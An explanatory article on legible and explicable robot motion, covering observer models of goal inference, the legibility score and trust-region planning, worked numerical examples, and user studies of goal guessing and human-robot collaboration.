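# Legible and explicable robot behaviour: can an agent's actions be made to show its intentions?

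## What does it mean for a robot's behaviour to be readable?

A robot's behaviour is readable if a person watching can work out what the robot's goal is and what it will do next. Two research fields study how to produce such behaviour. Human-robot interaction, the study of people and robots that share a space or a task, has mostly worked on *legible* motion, which shows early where the robot is heading. Automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions, has mostly worked on *explicable* behaviour, which stays close to what the person expects the robot to do.

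The vocabulary is not fully settled. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished legibility from predictability, which roboticists had tended to conflate, and planning researchers later extended legibility from single movements to whole tasks. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) found that researchers were still using "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings.

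### A robot, a person and a table

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses a running example in which a robot and a person clear a table together. An empty bottle and a plate stand close together on the far side, with the bottle on the left. The robot's arm starts to move towards them. The person wants to pick up whichever object the robot leaves, and has to choose while the arm is still moving. Waiting until the gripper closes wastes time, but after a wrong guess both reach for the same object.

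The person is the *observer*, who watches the agent and draws conclusions from what it does. The bottle and the plate are the *candidate goals*, which the observer is supposed to be choosing between. This set is a simplification, since the arm might be on its way to wipe up a spill, and whoever programs the robot decides which goals to leave out.

A robot cannot read a person's thoughts, so its designers write an *observer model*, a mathematical approximation of how the person infers the robot's goal. The model takes the movement so far and returns a probability for each candidate goal. Dragan and Srinivasa draw these probabilities as small bars beside the moving hand, one for each object, which start out equal and diverge as the hand advances. To be readable, the robot plans movements for which the model gives its actual goal a high probability. This helps the person only to the extent that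 the model matches her reasoning.

### From action to goal, and from goal to action

The structure of the observer model comes from psychology. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, distinguish two inferences people constantly make about each other. One is from action to goal, as when someone sees a friend busy with coffee things in the kitchen and concludes that there will soon be a cup of coffee. The other is from goal to action, so someone who already knows that the friend is making coffee expects her to fetch water, heat it and put coffee in a cup. In practice, people combine the two. If the friend reaches for the box of tea bags, the observer notices that this isn't the expected action and changes the inferred goal from coffee to tea.

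When the person at the table wonders which object the arm is heading for, she is inferring its goal from its movement. If she has just asked for the bottle, she already knows the goal and instead predicts the arm's path so that she can keep clear of it.

Neither inference, from goal to action or from action to goal, has a unique answer. There are countless ways to make coffee, including growing the beans first. Csibra and Gergely list several things a friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup might be trying to do: fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water or play with it. They compare the problem to vision, where infinitely many arrangements of objects could produce the same image on the eye. The visual system narrows the possibilities by making assumptions, such as that light comes from above. That assumption is usually true outdoors but can mislead when the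 light comes from a lamp on the floor.

According to the *principle of rational action*, people expect an agent to take an efficient route to its goal, given the obstacles and options it faces. An observer who knows the goal therefore expects the most efficient action, and one who sees the action infers the goal by looking for the end state that the action would bring about efficiently.

Csibra and Gergely also consider two other ways in which people might work out an actor's goals, and both are hard to apply to robots. An observer could recall what the same action led to last time, but that doesn't help with a movement she has never seen. Or she could ask what she would want if she were moving like that, which assumes that the actor has a body and preferences like hers. Reasoning from efficiency requires neither familiarity with the movement nor similarity to the actor. There is good evidence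 that people apply it widely. Csibra and Gergely cite experiments in which infants expected efficient action from people, hands, puppets, geometric shapes on a screen and robots. The origins of this expectation are less clear, and Liu and Spelke (2016) treat them as an open question.

An observer who applies the principle without knowing what constrains the agent will misjudge what is efficient for it. If the robot's elbow has a limited range, its most efficient path to the plate may start with a swing to the left, which the person at the table will read as a reach for the bottle.

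### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a computation. A planner takes a goal and a description of the surroundings and produces an efficient course of action. Inverse planning works backwards from an observed action to find which goal would have made it efficient.

Roughly, the observer at the table considers, for each candidate goal, how likely an agent with that goal would be to move as the arm has moved so far. An agent heading for the bottle would probably veer a little left, unlike one heading for the plate. She then weights these likelihoods by how plausible each goal was beforehand (perhaps the robot always starts with the glassware) to get a probability for each goal. If the arm comes straight up the middle, the movement is about equally efficient for both objects and she learns almost nothing.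 A path that is somewhat inefficient for reaching the bottle can still be strong evidence for that goal if it is much more inefficient for reaching the plate.

The model assumes that agents choose the best action only with some probability, so a wobble in the arm makes a goal less likely without ruling it out. The model also has to start with assumptions about goals. Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be wandering erratically towards a fixed destination, or have changed her mind, or have posted a letter and be heading to her next errand. An observer model that allows only fixed destinations cannot produce either of the last two explanations.

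Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model with people's judgements in three experiments where adults watched animated figures move through simple mazes towards objects. They report quantitative support for the view that people infer goals approximately rationally and flexibly consider different kinds of goal. This is decent evidence for the method in the setting where it was easiest to test. The mazes were small, there were only a few possible goals, all visible, and the models were based on the assumption that each figure knew its whole surroundings.

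### Four ways to reach for a bottle

If the robot's goal is the bottle, its arm can reach it in ways that look quite different to the person across the table.

*Functional motion* reaches the goal and avoids collisions. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, notes that most research on robot motion has aimed only for this, which is reasonable for a robot that packs parts or vacuums a floor alone. Many planners for functional motion search by random sampling, so an arm clearing a bottle may rise over a plate and come down on the bottle from behind, then take another path the next time. It succeeds, but a person watching can neither anticipate the path nor tell from it what the arm is reaching for.

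*Predictable motion* matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The person who asked for the bottle expects the arm to go more or less straight to it. In the simplest model that Dragan uses, the expected motion is a straight line at constant speed. A robot that moves this way will not startle the person who asked. But the plate is right beside the bottle, and straight lines to the two objects look much alike, so a second person who did not hear the request could not tell until the last moment which one the arm was going to take.

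*Legible motion* lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Here the arm bows out to the left, away from the plate, and the second person can tell early that it is going for the bottle. This makes the path longer, and the person who made the request may wonder why the arm is taking a detour.

Earlier work in robotics often assumed that a robot which moved as expected would thereby make its intentions clear. Where the objects stand far apart this is true enough, because only one goal explains the expected motion. Where they stand close together it fails, and Dragan and Srinivasa trace the failure to the direction of the two inferences: predictability depends on going from goal to motion, legibility on going from motion to goal. Dragan adds a point about what a planner has to search for. An observer model compares goals, while a robot that wants to be understood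 must compare motions and pick the one that best separates its goal from the others. The motion that people would most expect for the bottle need not be the one that best sets the bottle apart. (How a planner scores motions for this is the subject of the next section.)

Dragan uses handwriting to explain the difference between predictable and legible behaviour. People writing in a diary fall back on habit, and the result is predictable in the sense that friends who know them would expect that scrawl. People writing for someone else form their letters more carefully than they would for themselves, so that the reader can make them out. This writing is legible, but friends would not expect to find it in the diary.

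*Explicable behaviour* usually concerns a whole plan, which is explicable when it is close to the one the observer would expect, given her picture of the robot's goal, abilities and constraints. Say the robot has picked up the bottle and must take it to the kitchen. The person expects it to go through the near door, but its arm sticks out and would hit the door frame, so its most efficient plan is to go round the table and through the far door. She doesn't know about the arm, so this looks to her like a pointless detour. The explicable choice is the near door, if the robot can manage it, say by folding its arm and going slowly. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) illustrates the same problem with a robot on a grid whose protruding arm might hit a wall.

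Sreedharan and colleagues measure explicability by how far the robot's plan is from the closest plan the observer expects. The robot therefore needs two models, one of what it can do and one of what the observer thinks it can do, and the interesting cases are those where the two differ. The planning section covers how a robot trades its own costs against the observer's expectations.

In Dragan's usage, "explicable" and "predictable" are close in meaning. Both describe behaviour that matches an observer's expectations, but explicability takes into account everything the observer believes about the robot. Planning researchers define "predictable" more narrowly, which often causes confusion. They call a plan predictable when few ways of finishing it remain after its first steps. Chakraborti and colleagues show that a plan can then be explicable without being predictable, or predictable without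 being explicable. If two routes to the kitchen are equally short, either is explicable, but the observer cannot tell which one the robot will take until it turns. Conversely, an odd first step may leave only one way to finish, which makes the rest of the plan easy to foresee even though the plan as a whole makes no sense to the observer.

### Goals that someone wrote down, and goals that nobody did

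In all the work discussed so far, the robot's goal was specified in advance. Sreedharan and colleagues define a planning problem by five written parts: the facts that can be true or false, the available actions, the starting state, the goal, and the cost of each action. The designer of Dragan's robot also gives the planner its goal before the robot moves, so anyone who doubts that the arm is reaching for the bottle can look it up. Legible motion therefore has a well-defined purpose, to convey a goal the program already contains, and an experimenter can mark an observer's guess right or wrong.

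Even with a planner, an observer can find the behaviour readable and still guess the wrong goal. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a plan can be explicable or predictable with respect to a goal that is not the agent's own, because the agent may achieve the expected goal while doing something else. The true goal may not even be among those the observer considers. But a planner's goal is written down, so the observer's guess can be checked against it.

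A trained policy offers no such check. A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts that rule over many trials so that the robot's behaviour earns more reward. The designers write the reward with an *intended goal* in mind, but the finished policy is typically a large array of numbers with no entry for the goal. Some policies do accept an instruction such as "bottle" as an input, but training still determines what they do with it.

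Suppose the designers train the arm to remove bottles, and on every training table the bottle stands to the left of the plate. A policy that reaches for bottles and a policy that reaches for whatever is on the left will make the same movements and collect the same reward. "The object on the left" would be a *proxy goal*, one that coincides with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization. On the table in this example, the bottle is also on the left. Under either policy, the arm bows out to the left and the person concludes that its goal is the bottle, because the bottle and the plate were the only goals she had in mind.

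The policy's *learned goal* is the one that best explains its behaviour across situations, including situations it was not trained on. Nobody can look this goal up, so even the designers have to infer it from what the arm does. On tables like this one, they can infer it no better than the person sitting across from the arm.

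## How does a robot plan a motion that shows its goal early?

Once designers have specified a robot's goal, the robot can search for the movement that would let an observer guess that goal soonest. This search needs a measure of how clear a movement is. Dragan and colleagues proposed one in 2013 that depends only on the quantity the observer expects the robot to keep low. In *Generating Legible Motion*, published the same year, Dragan and Srinivasa turned the measure into a planning method that starts from the expected movement and changes it little by little to raise its score. They also found that the changes need a limit, because the movements with the highest scores can be absurd.

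Some earlier methods only made the robot more predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa also describe planners that kept the robot's hand visible to the observer, and others that used animation techniques, such as a small wind-up before the main action. None of these methods computes what the observer would conclude from the movement.

### The cost that the observer expects

Under the principle of rational action, observers expect efficient movement, so the planner needs a measure of efficiency that it can compute. This measure is the cost C, a function that assigns each whole path a number, lower for paths the observer would find more efficient. The simplest choice for C is the length of the path. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use half the squared speed, added up over the movement, which is lowest for a straight line at constant speed.

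C describes the observer's expectations and need not match anything inside the robot. For example, an arm's motors might be laid out so that a curved path uses the least energy. If the person watching expects a straight reach, C should still be lowest for the straight path.

As in Baker and colleagues' model, every path gets some probability, and costlier paths get less. Dragan derives how much less from the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for choosing a probability distribution when one knows little. Suppose the observer expects the robot's paths to have a certain average cost and expects nothing more specific than that. Many distributions over paths have this average, and the rule selects the one that assumes least beyond it:

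P(path) ∝ exp(−C[path])

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less probable. Dragan also scores predictability as exp(−C), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the cost rises.

The derivation also puts a multiplier on the cost, which sets how strictly the observer expects efficiency. Dragan absorbs it into C, where it is easy to overlook, but the numbers depend on it. For example, measuring the same path in centimetres instead of decimetres makes its cost ten times as high and the imagined observer ten times as strict.

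### From the path so far to a probability for each goal

Call the starting position S, the hand's current position Q and a candidate goal G. Inverse planning weights each goal's likelihood by its plausibility beforehand, which Bayes' rule writes as

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the prior and P(path so far | G) is the likelihood. To find the likelihood, take all the paths that lead from S to G, count each according to its probability, and ask what share of them begin with the movement that the observer has seen. Costs add up along a path, so the share is

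exp(−C[path so far]) × (sum of exp(−C) over all paths from Q to G) ÷ (sum of exp(−C) over all paths from S to G)

These sums are integrals, since there are infinitely many paths. Dragan notes that a computer can evaluate them exactly when the robot has few ways to move, as a point on a plane does. For an arm with many joints, the exact calculation takes too much computation, so she uses an approximation called Laplace's method. Because probability drops exponentially with cost, the sum depends mostly on the lowest-cost path and the paths close to it. If the cost rises around that path roughly like the sides of a bowl, the whole sum is about equal to a constant times exp(−V), where V is the path's cost. The constant depends on how steep the bowl is. For a quadratic cost such as squared speed, Dragan and Srinivasa treat the steepness as the same everywhere, so the constant cancels.

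Write V_G(Q) for the cheapest remaining cost from Q to G, and V_G(S) for the cheapest cost from the start. The result is the goal-inference formula:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S))

The top of the fraction depends on the cost of the best route to G that includes the movement already made, and the bottom depends on the cost of the best route from the starting point. The difference between these costs is what the robot has wasted if G is its goal. The formula starts with each goal's prior probability and reduces it exponentially as that waste increases.

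Dividing by exp(−V_G(S)) makes the formula return the prior before the robot moves, because the robot has not yet departed from an efficient path to any goal. Without the division, the formula would initially give the nearest object the highest probability.

In this formula, the cost of the path so far is the same for every candidate goal, as long as the observer expects the same kind of efficiency whichever object the robot is after. That cost therefore cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one, so the path affects them only through the hand's current position. If the hand circles the table three times before returning to Q, the probabilities are the same as if it had gone straight there.

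### Scoring a movement and improving it

The legibility score is the probability of the true goal averaged over the movement, with more weight on the earlier moments:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. It is then highest at the start and reaches zero on arrival.

To find a path with a high score, Dragan and Srinivasa use gradient ascent, which works much like walking uphill in fog by always stepping in the steepest direction. The planner begins with the cheapest, most predictable path and stores it as a list of points. For each point it computes which small shift would raise the score fastest. Shifting each point separately would leave a jagged path, so the planner spreads every shift over the rest of the path, and it also limits the size of each step. Then it recomputes the shifts for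 the new path and repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times. (Run the other way, the same procedure can hide a goal, which a later section takes up.)

### Two objects on a table

Suppose the robot's hand starts at (0, 0) as seen from above, with the plate at (1, 4) and the bottle at (−1, 4). This time the robot is reaching for the plate. The cost of a motion is its path length, and the observer initially considers both objects equally likely goals. Both are 4.12 units from the start.

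If the hand goes straight to the plate, it passes through (0.5, 2) halfway. Passing through this point adds nothing to the route to the plate, but it makes the route to the bottle 4.56 units long, which is 0.44 longer than necessary. That difference makes the plate exp(0.44), or about 1.55, times as probable as the bottle. The plate's probability is therefore 0.61, so halfway through the movement the observer can guess the goal only slightly better than by chance.

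If the hand swings out through (1.5, 2) before turning in towards the plate, it has travelled 2.5 units at that point and has 2.06 to go, so its path is 0.44 units longer than a straight line from the start to the plate. If it went to the bottle from there, it would have 3.20 units to go, and its path would be 1.58 units longer than a straight line. The difference is now 1.14, and the plate's probability rises to 0.76. The table adds a much wider detour through (3, 2). The scores in the last column assume that each path takes the same total time at constant speed and that the weight is T − t.

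| Path passes through | Length | Extra length | Probability of the plate at that point | Legibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), the direct path | 4.12 | none | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| (1.5, 2) | 4.56 | 11% | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| (3, 2) | 6.43 | 56% | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The near detour makes the goal much clearer for little extra distance, while the wide one adds little more clarity for a lot of extra distance. The bottle can never be more than 2 units further from the hand than the plate is, because the two objects are 2 units apart and the hand could always go to the plate first and then across to the bottle. The difference in waste therefore cannot exceed 2, so the odds cannot exceed exp(2), about 7.4 to 1, and the probability cannot exceed 0.88. Swinging out further at the same height brings the probability closer to 0.88 without reaching it.

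The formula gives only 0.88 even when the gripper is on the plate, though a person who saw it arrive there would be nearly sure of the goal. The value is this low because the multiplier in C describes an observer who doesn't find a 2-unit detour very surprising. If the multiplier were three times as large, the direct path would give 0.79 at its midpoint and the near detour 0.97, and the value at the plate would be above 0.99. Because path length is not a quadratic cost, these numbers show how the formula behaves but only roughly approximate the full sums over paths.

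The scores for a real arm can be just as close together. Dragan and Srinivasa designed two reaches for HERB, a two-armed robot, toward an object that had another close to it. The more legible reach scored 0.67 for legibility and the more predictable one 0.63. Their predictability scores were 0.42 and 0.54.

The outward swing is a form of exaggeration, one of the twelve classic principles of animation. Dragan and Srinivasa stress that it emerged from the optimisation without their programming it. In the example, it arises because a step to the right adds more to the remaining path to the bottle than to the remaining path to the plate (which it may even shorten at first), and so raises the probability that the plate is the goal.

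### Why the best score can belong to an absurd movement

In the example, swinging the hand out further always makes the goal a little clearer. With squared speed as the cost, the plate's probability approaches 1 as the hand moves right, instead of levelling off below it. If the rest of the movement lasts one unit of time, the lowest remaining cost is half the squared distance to the goal, and the plate's probability at the same three points is 0.73, 0.95 and 0.998. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, for two goals and this cost, the direction of improvement at every point along the path runs from the wrong goal towards the right one, and the improvement vanishes only at infinity. An optimiser will therefore keep pushing the path sideways for as long as it runs, so the motion can become arbitrarily strange.

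A person watching would have stopped considering the plate and the bottle long before this. She might decide that the robot was broken, or that it was after something else. The formula can't represent either possibility. It divides all the probability between the candidate goals, however badly each one explains the movement, and the cost of the movement so far cancels out. A hand on the far side of the room is badly placed to reach the plate and even worse placed to reach the bottle, so the plate gets nearly all the probability.

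Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is a *trust region*, a limit on how costly, and therefore how unexpected, the path may become:

C[path] ≤ β

When the cost is path length, the points the hand can visit on a path no longer than β fill an ellipse whose foci are the start and the goal. If β is 4.56, the length of the near detour, the hand can never be more than about 0.98 units from the direct line, and the path through (3, 2) is too long.

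While the path's cost is below β, gradient ascent runs as before. Once the cost reaches β, the planner removes the part of each step that would raise it and, if the cost has drifted, adds a small correction to bring it back to β. Dragan and Srinivasa show that this amounts to gradient ascent on the legibility score minus a weight times the cost. The designer can therefore choose either the limit, which determines the weight, or the weight, which determines the cost. For example, with a weight of 0.08 per unit of length, the direct path in the table scores 0.25, the near detour 0.28 and the wide detour 0.19, so the near detour is the best of the three.

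Choosing β requires a judgement about people that the mathematics does not supply. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest looking for the point at which further optimisation makes a movement harder for real observers to read, which they tried to locate in the user tests covered in the next section. A robot might also learn β for a particular user, or set it according to how ambiguous the scene is. A single fixed value is unlikely to work, because a β of 4.56 allows a comfortable detour to an object 4.12 units away but almost none to an object at 4.5.

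The trust region limits the robot to movements for which the observer model is a reasonable guess about how people infer its goal. It doesn't change the model, which remains just as wrong about movements outside the region.

### How the scene changes the movement

The robot has to exaggerate more when the objects are closer together. If the plate and the bottle in the example stood 1 unit apart instead of 2, the direct path would give the plate a probability of only 0.53 at its midpoint, and no detour could raise it above 0.73. If they stood 8 units apart, the direct path would already give 0.97 and a detour would be unnecessary. A short reach also needs more exaggeration than a long one. When the whole scene shrinks by half, the direct path gives 0.55, because the difference between the hand's distances to the two objects also halves, which makes its position weaker evidence of its goal.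 Dragan and Srinivasa find the same effect of reach length in their optimised paths.

If we add a cup at (0, 4), between the plate and the bottle, and the robot heads for the cup, the straight path gives the cup a probability of 0.36 at the halfway point, hardly better than the one-in-three chance it started with. Swinging right to (0.5, 2) lowers this to 0.35 and raises the plate's probability to 0.40, and swinging left does the same for the bottle. For a target in the middle, the most legible path and the most predictable path are the same. No other motion in the plane would make the goal clearer, so the robot would have to tell the person some other way, perhaps by speaking. A hand-written rule such as "exaggerate" would make the robot's goal less clear here unless someone added an exception.

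The weight f(t) determines when the exaggeration happens. If it is highest at the start, the path bulges early, and if it stays high for longer, the bulge comes later. Putting all the weight on the final instant would make the shape of the path irrelevant, because every path ends at the goal.

Obstacles change C, since an observer expects the robot to keep clear of them. Dragan and Srinivasa tried a cost that adds a penalty for coming close to an obstacle, taken from an existing motion planner called CHOMP. The most predictable path then stays well away from the obstacle. The legible path moves much closer to it than the observer would expect, because the hand's position there best shows which goal it is heading for. Legible motion keeps away only from the other candidate goals, so Dragan's general planner has a separate term for avoiding collisions, which it combines with the legibility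 or predictability score.

An observer's prior can undo the effect of a legible motion. Someone who starts out thinking the bottle three times as likely as the plate will give the plate a probability of about 0.51 when the hand passes through (1.5, 2), while an observer with equal priors would give it 0.76. Dragan assumes equal priors, and notes that the task and the robot's earlier actions could supply better ones. Beliefs about what the robot can do might also affect the prior, since someone who thinks the gripper is too clumsy for a plate will consider the plate an unlikely goal.

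### What the robot needs to know and compute

C is the hardest of the method's inputs to get right. People expect a dot on a screen to move in a nearly straight line. For an arm with seven joints, Dragan and Srinivasa used squared speed in the joint angles as C, and the hand traced curves much like those in the two-dimensional examples. They advise caution about this result because nobody knows whether people expect an arm to minimise that quantity. The joints' most direct movement can carry the hand along a curve, and this may seem very odd on a robot that doesn't look much like a person.

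A robot could instead learn C from the observer, who would demonstrate the movements she expects. The technique, inverse optimal control, looks for a cost that would make the demonstrations efficient. Dragan reports that it works for robots with few ways to move, such as wheeled ones, but becomes intractable for arms with many joints. Alternatively, the robot can keep C and show people its movements until they expect them. Early results suggested that this helps when C is squared speed, but much less when C is unnatural to people.

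The planner also needs V_G, the lowest cost of getting from a given point to goal G, for every candidate goal at every point along the path. When the cost is based on squared speed and there are no obstacles, a short formula gives V_G, and Dragan and Srinivasa's planner runs in real time even for the seven-jointed arm. With obstacles, there is no such formula, and finding each value is a separate planning problem. Improving a 100-point path over 1,000 rounds with two candidate goals would mean solving 200,000 of these problems.

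An approximate V_G may be enough, since the planner only uses it to compare goals. An error that adds the same amount for every goal cancels out. Dragan and Srinivasa similarly argue that ignoring whole components of C could make the cost estimate very inaccurate but still have little effect on legibility.

In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) still define legibility with the 2013 score, but they call the observer's probabilities impractical to obtain directly. They instead put a bell curve around each object, so that an object becomes more probable as the hand gets nearer to it. This is quick to compute, and they use it to label example paths for training a neural network (a later section covers learned methods). The approximation is equivalent to using squared distance for V_G and leaving out the correction for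 the starting position, so if one object is closer to the start, it gets a higher probability before the robot has moved. It also ignores speed. Shi and colleagues tested it only in simulation, without human observers, so how well it matches people's guesses is unknown.

Even when C and V_G are known, gradient ascent may stop at a path that is better than its neighbours but worse than some very different path. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that the legibility score can have several peaks even for the simplest cost. Obstacles make this worse. If the initial path passes to the left of a vase, the search will probably keep it on the left, because small changes to the right would take it through the vase. The result therefore depends on the starting path, and the predictable path, which is the natural one to start from, may lead to a poor result.

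Dragan's thesis offers two general remedies for this. The planner can learn from earlier movements which starting paths tend to lead to good results. It can also choose where the movement ends, since a gripper can usually take hold of a bottle from many sides, which gives it more ways round an obstacle. Dragan and Srinivasa think this freedom could also make the robot's motion more legible. An arm might approach the bottle from the side when the observer needs to know its goal early, and from nearer the front when the observer already knows it.

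## Do people infer goals better from legible motion?

The legibility score predicts how soon an observer will recognise a robot's goal. Researchers have to test this prediction by showing the movements to people. In several experiments, people recognised the goal sooner from legible motion when they had a few known objects to choose between and a direct movement left the goal unclear. In other tasks legible motion made no measurable difference, and in one experiment exaggerating the movement made people's guesses worse.

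### Guessing the goal from a video

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, and split them between two experiments. Both used videos of a character reaching for one of two objects close together. The character was a dot on a screen (the "point robot"), the robot HERB or a human. Each character reached in two ways, one more predictable and one more legible. The legible reach swung out to the right, away from the other object.

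In the goal-guessing experiment, each participant watched one video, stopped it as soon as they knew which object was the character's goal, and named it. The researchers slowed the videos down, cropped out the human's head so that the eyes could not reveal the goal, and kept HERB's timing, elbow and fingers the same in both reaches.

A wrong guess scored 0, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. The average was 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, while random guesses at random moments would have averaged 2.5. If the type of motion made no difference, a gap this large would turn up only about 2% of the time (p = 0.019). But the effect was small, as the type of motion accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores (η² = 0.02).

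Scoring every wrong guess as 0 is harsh, because anyone who had kept watching would eventually have seen the answer. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also estimated how likely viewers were to be right at each moment, assuming that everyone began with an even chance and was certain by the end. By this estimate, viewers of legible motion were more likely to be right throughout. The advantage looked large for the dot and for HERB but smaller for the human, whose viewers were usually right but answered late. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even slight oddities make them hesitate. This is plausible, but there was no statistically reliable difference between the characters.

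### What people expected HERB to do

In the other experiment, participants knew the goal in advance. They imagined the path the character would take and drew it. They then watched both reaches and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched what they had imagined. The predictable reach scored 0.8 higher on average, again a small effect (η² = 0.02).

The result differed between characters. For the dot and the human, most people drew a straight line, and they rated the predictable reach as closer to what they had drawn. (For the human, the paper gives p = 0.28, which would not be a significant difference. It is reported as one, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) For HERB, some people drew straight lines and others drew curves much like the legible reach. The reach that was predictable according to the formula matched their expectations no better than the legible one.

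To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without technical training what path they would expect HERB to take. All five described different paths. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another also expected it to come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a person. The third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, along two straight segments. The fourth thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

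The cost function had been based on the assumption that everyone expects HERB to reach smoothly and directly. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to each observer, which is a serious difficulty for any method that starts from a single cost function. HERB's legible reach still helped viewers guess the goal, which fits Dragan and Srinivasa's argument that a rough cost function can be enough for comparing goals.

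### How much exaggeration is too much?

Dragan and Srinivasa also tested whether legible motion needs a trust region. Their planner produced seven paths for the dot: the predictable path and six with cost limits β of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people, each of whom watched a 28-second video of one path and stopped it when they knew the goal. The researchers kept 297 responses after removing incomplete answers and people who failed an attention check.

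The limit had a much larger effect (η² = 0.2) than the choice of reach did in the 432-person study. Every path with a β of 20 or more scored better than the predictable path, and the average score peaked at β = 40. The larger effect may be partly because the dot was the only character, and people's drawings had shown that the cost function suited it well. The planner had also optimised these paths, and some strayed far from the direct line.

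Dragan and Srinivasa expected scores to fall at the highest limits, when the path became bizarre, but the scores did not fall significantly. This may have been because almost nobody answered during the middle of the path. With a very large limit, most people stopped the video near the start, when the dot was already veering to one side, and the rest tended to wait until the end. The score therefore contained little information about how people interpreted the middle.

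In a follow-up with 90 people, the researchers therefore chose the stopping point themselves. They showed the first half of the path, asked for a guess and a confidence rating, and asked how far participants believed that the dot was going for neither object. They compared the predictable path with β = 40 and β = 320. Participants were more often right and more confident at β = 40 than at either extreme. (The paper prints p = 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320, but the accompanying t-value of 2.43 would give about 0.02 before any correction for multiple comparisons, so this also looks like a misprint.)

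The difference was even larger for "neither". People who saw the path with β = 320 believed much more strongly than those who saw β = 40 that the dot was heading for neither object (p < 0.001). The observer model cannot predict this because it assigns probability only to the two objects. Under the model, the most exaggerated path was the clearest, but people watching it began to doubt that the dot was heading for either object.

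This is good evidence that a limit is necessary. Based on the results from 432 people, Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a human character would need a tighter limit than the dot.

### Making tea beside a robot

Recognising a goal early is useful only if it helps people do something. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot fetched a coloured cup while the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour. Participants weren't told which cup came next, so they had to infer it from the arm's movement.

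Each round had four orders. The robot took the two front cups first and then the two at the back, so the participant already knew which cup it would take for the second and fourth orders. For the first order, the cups stood far enough apart that a direct reach made the goal clear. The comparison therefore depended on the third order, when the cups were further from the robot and closer together.

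After a practice round, each participant did one round with functional motion, one with predictable motion and one with legible motion, in varying order. All the movements took the same time. Participants knew only that they were trying three "programs". The functional planner searches at random, so the researchers generated several paths and used the one with the lowest legibility score. This makes functional motion look worse than it would on average.

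The main measure was coordination time, from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right colour or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 participants were quicker with legible motion. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others. On the first order, where the goal was already clear, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion.

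This gain was smaller over the whole task. Total task time, which ended when the last ingredient touched the tray, was clearly longer with functional motion, but the difference between predictable and legible motion was not significant (p = 0.27). In the video recordings, some participants guessed the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which used up part of the time they had saved. Still, 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion. A split this uneven would occur in fewer than one study in a hundred if the motion made no difference, so legible motion probably did save a little time.

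Twelve participants preferred legible motion, and it was also the most common choice when they had to pick the easiest program or the one they had been fastest with. On rating scales for fluency, trust, comfort and similar qualities, legible and predictable motion both scored far above functional motion but did not differ significantly from each other.

Participants mainly complained that functional motion was hard to coordinate with, and few seemed to feel unsafe. Some described the motion as purposeful, although a random search had generated the path. They thought the robot was searching for a cup or playing, and one said that it "tricked me".

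### Expectations that form after the fact

The researchers also asked participants how predictable each motion had been. Participants tended to rate legible motion higher than predictable motion, which the researchers had expected to score highest. Ratings of predictability and legibility correlated at 0.91, so the two scales were measuring almost the same thing.

When a movement had made the cup easy to identify, participants tended to describe it as natural, and sometimes even as direct or efficient. Some called the predictable motion inefficient, or wrongly said that it had first gone towards the other cup. Participants seem to have decided that the motion they coordinated with most easily was the one they would have expected, which Dragan and colleagues call rationalisation.

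To check this, the researchers removed the need to coordinate. They showed 16 people online a movement from the practice round, asked them to imagine how the robot would reach in the ambiguous arrangement, and then showed them both motions. Participants chose the predictable motion as the better match about 70% of the time (p = 0.0251). That p-value is exactly what 22 out of 32 choices would give, so each person probably chose twice, and the test treated the two answers as independent. The result supports the explanation, but less strongly than the p-value suggests.

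These findings matter for measuring predictability, because asking people after a task whether they expected a motion partly measures how well the task went. Having people draw the motion they expect beforehand, as in the experiment with 432 people, avoids this problem. The findings could also be good news for designers, since people may not mind the detour in a legible reach if it has just helped them. Dragan and colleagues leave open whether people would actually come to predict legible motion after working with it for longer.

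### Where exaggeration did not help

*Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018) begins with an experiment on how people make their own intentions clear. Fourteen volunteers reached for one of two bottles that stood 5 cm apart. In one condition the experimenter ignored them, and in the other they tried to show him which bottle they were after by movement alone. When trying to show him, they took longer to reach (750 milliseconds on average, up from 650) and opened the hand to its widest earlier, but did not exaggerate their paths much. Many also changed their grip, for instance by taking the further bottle from above.

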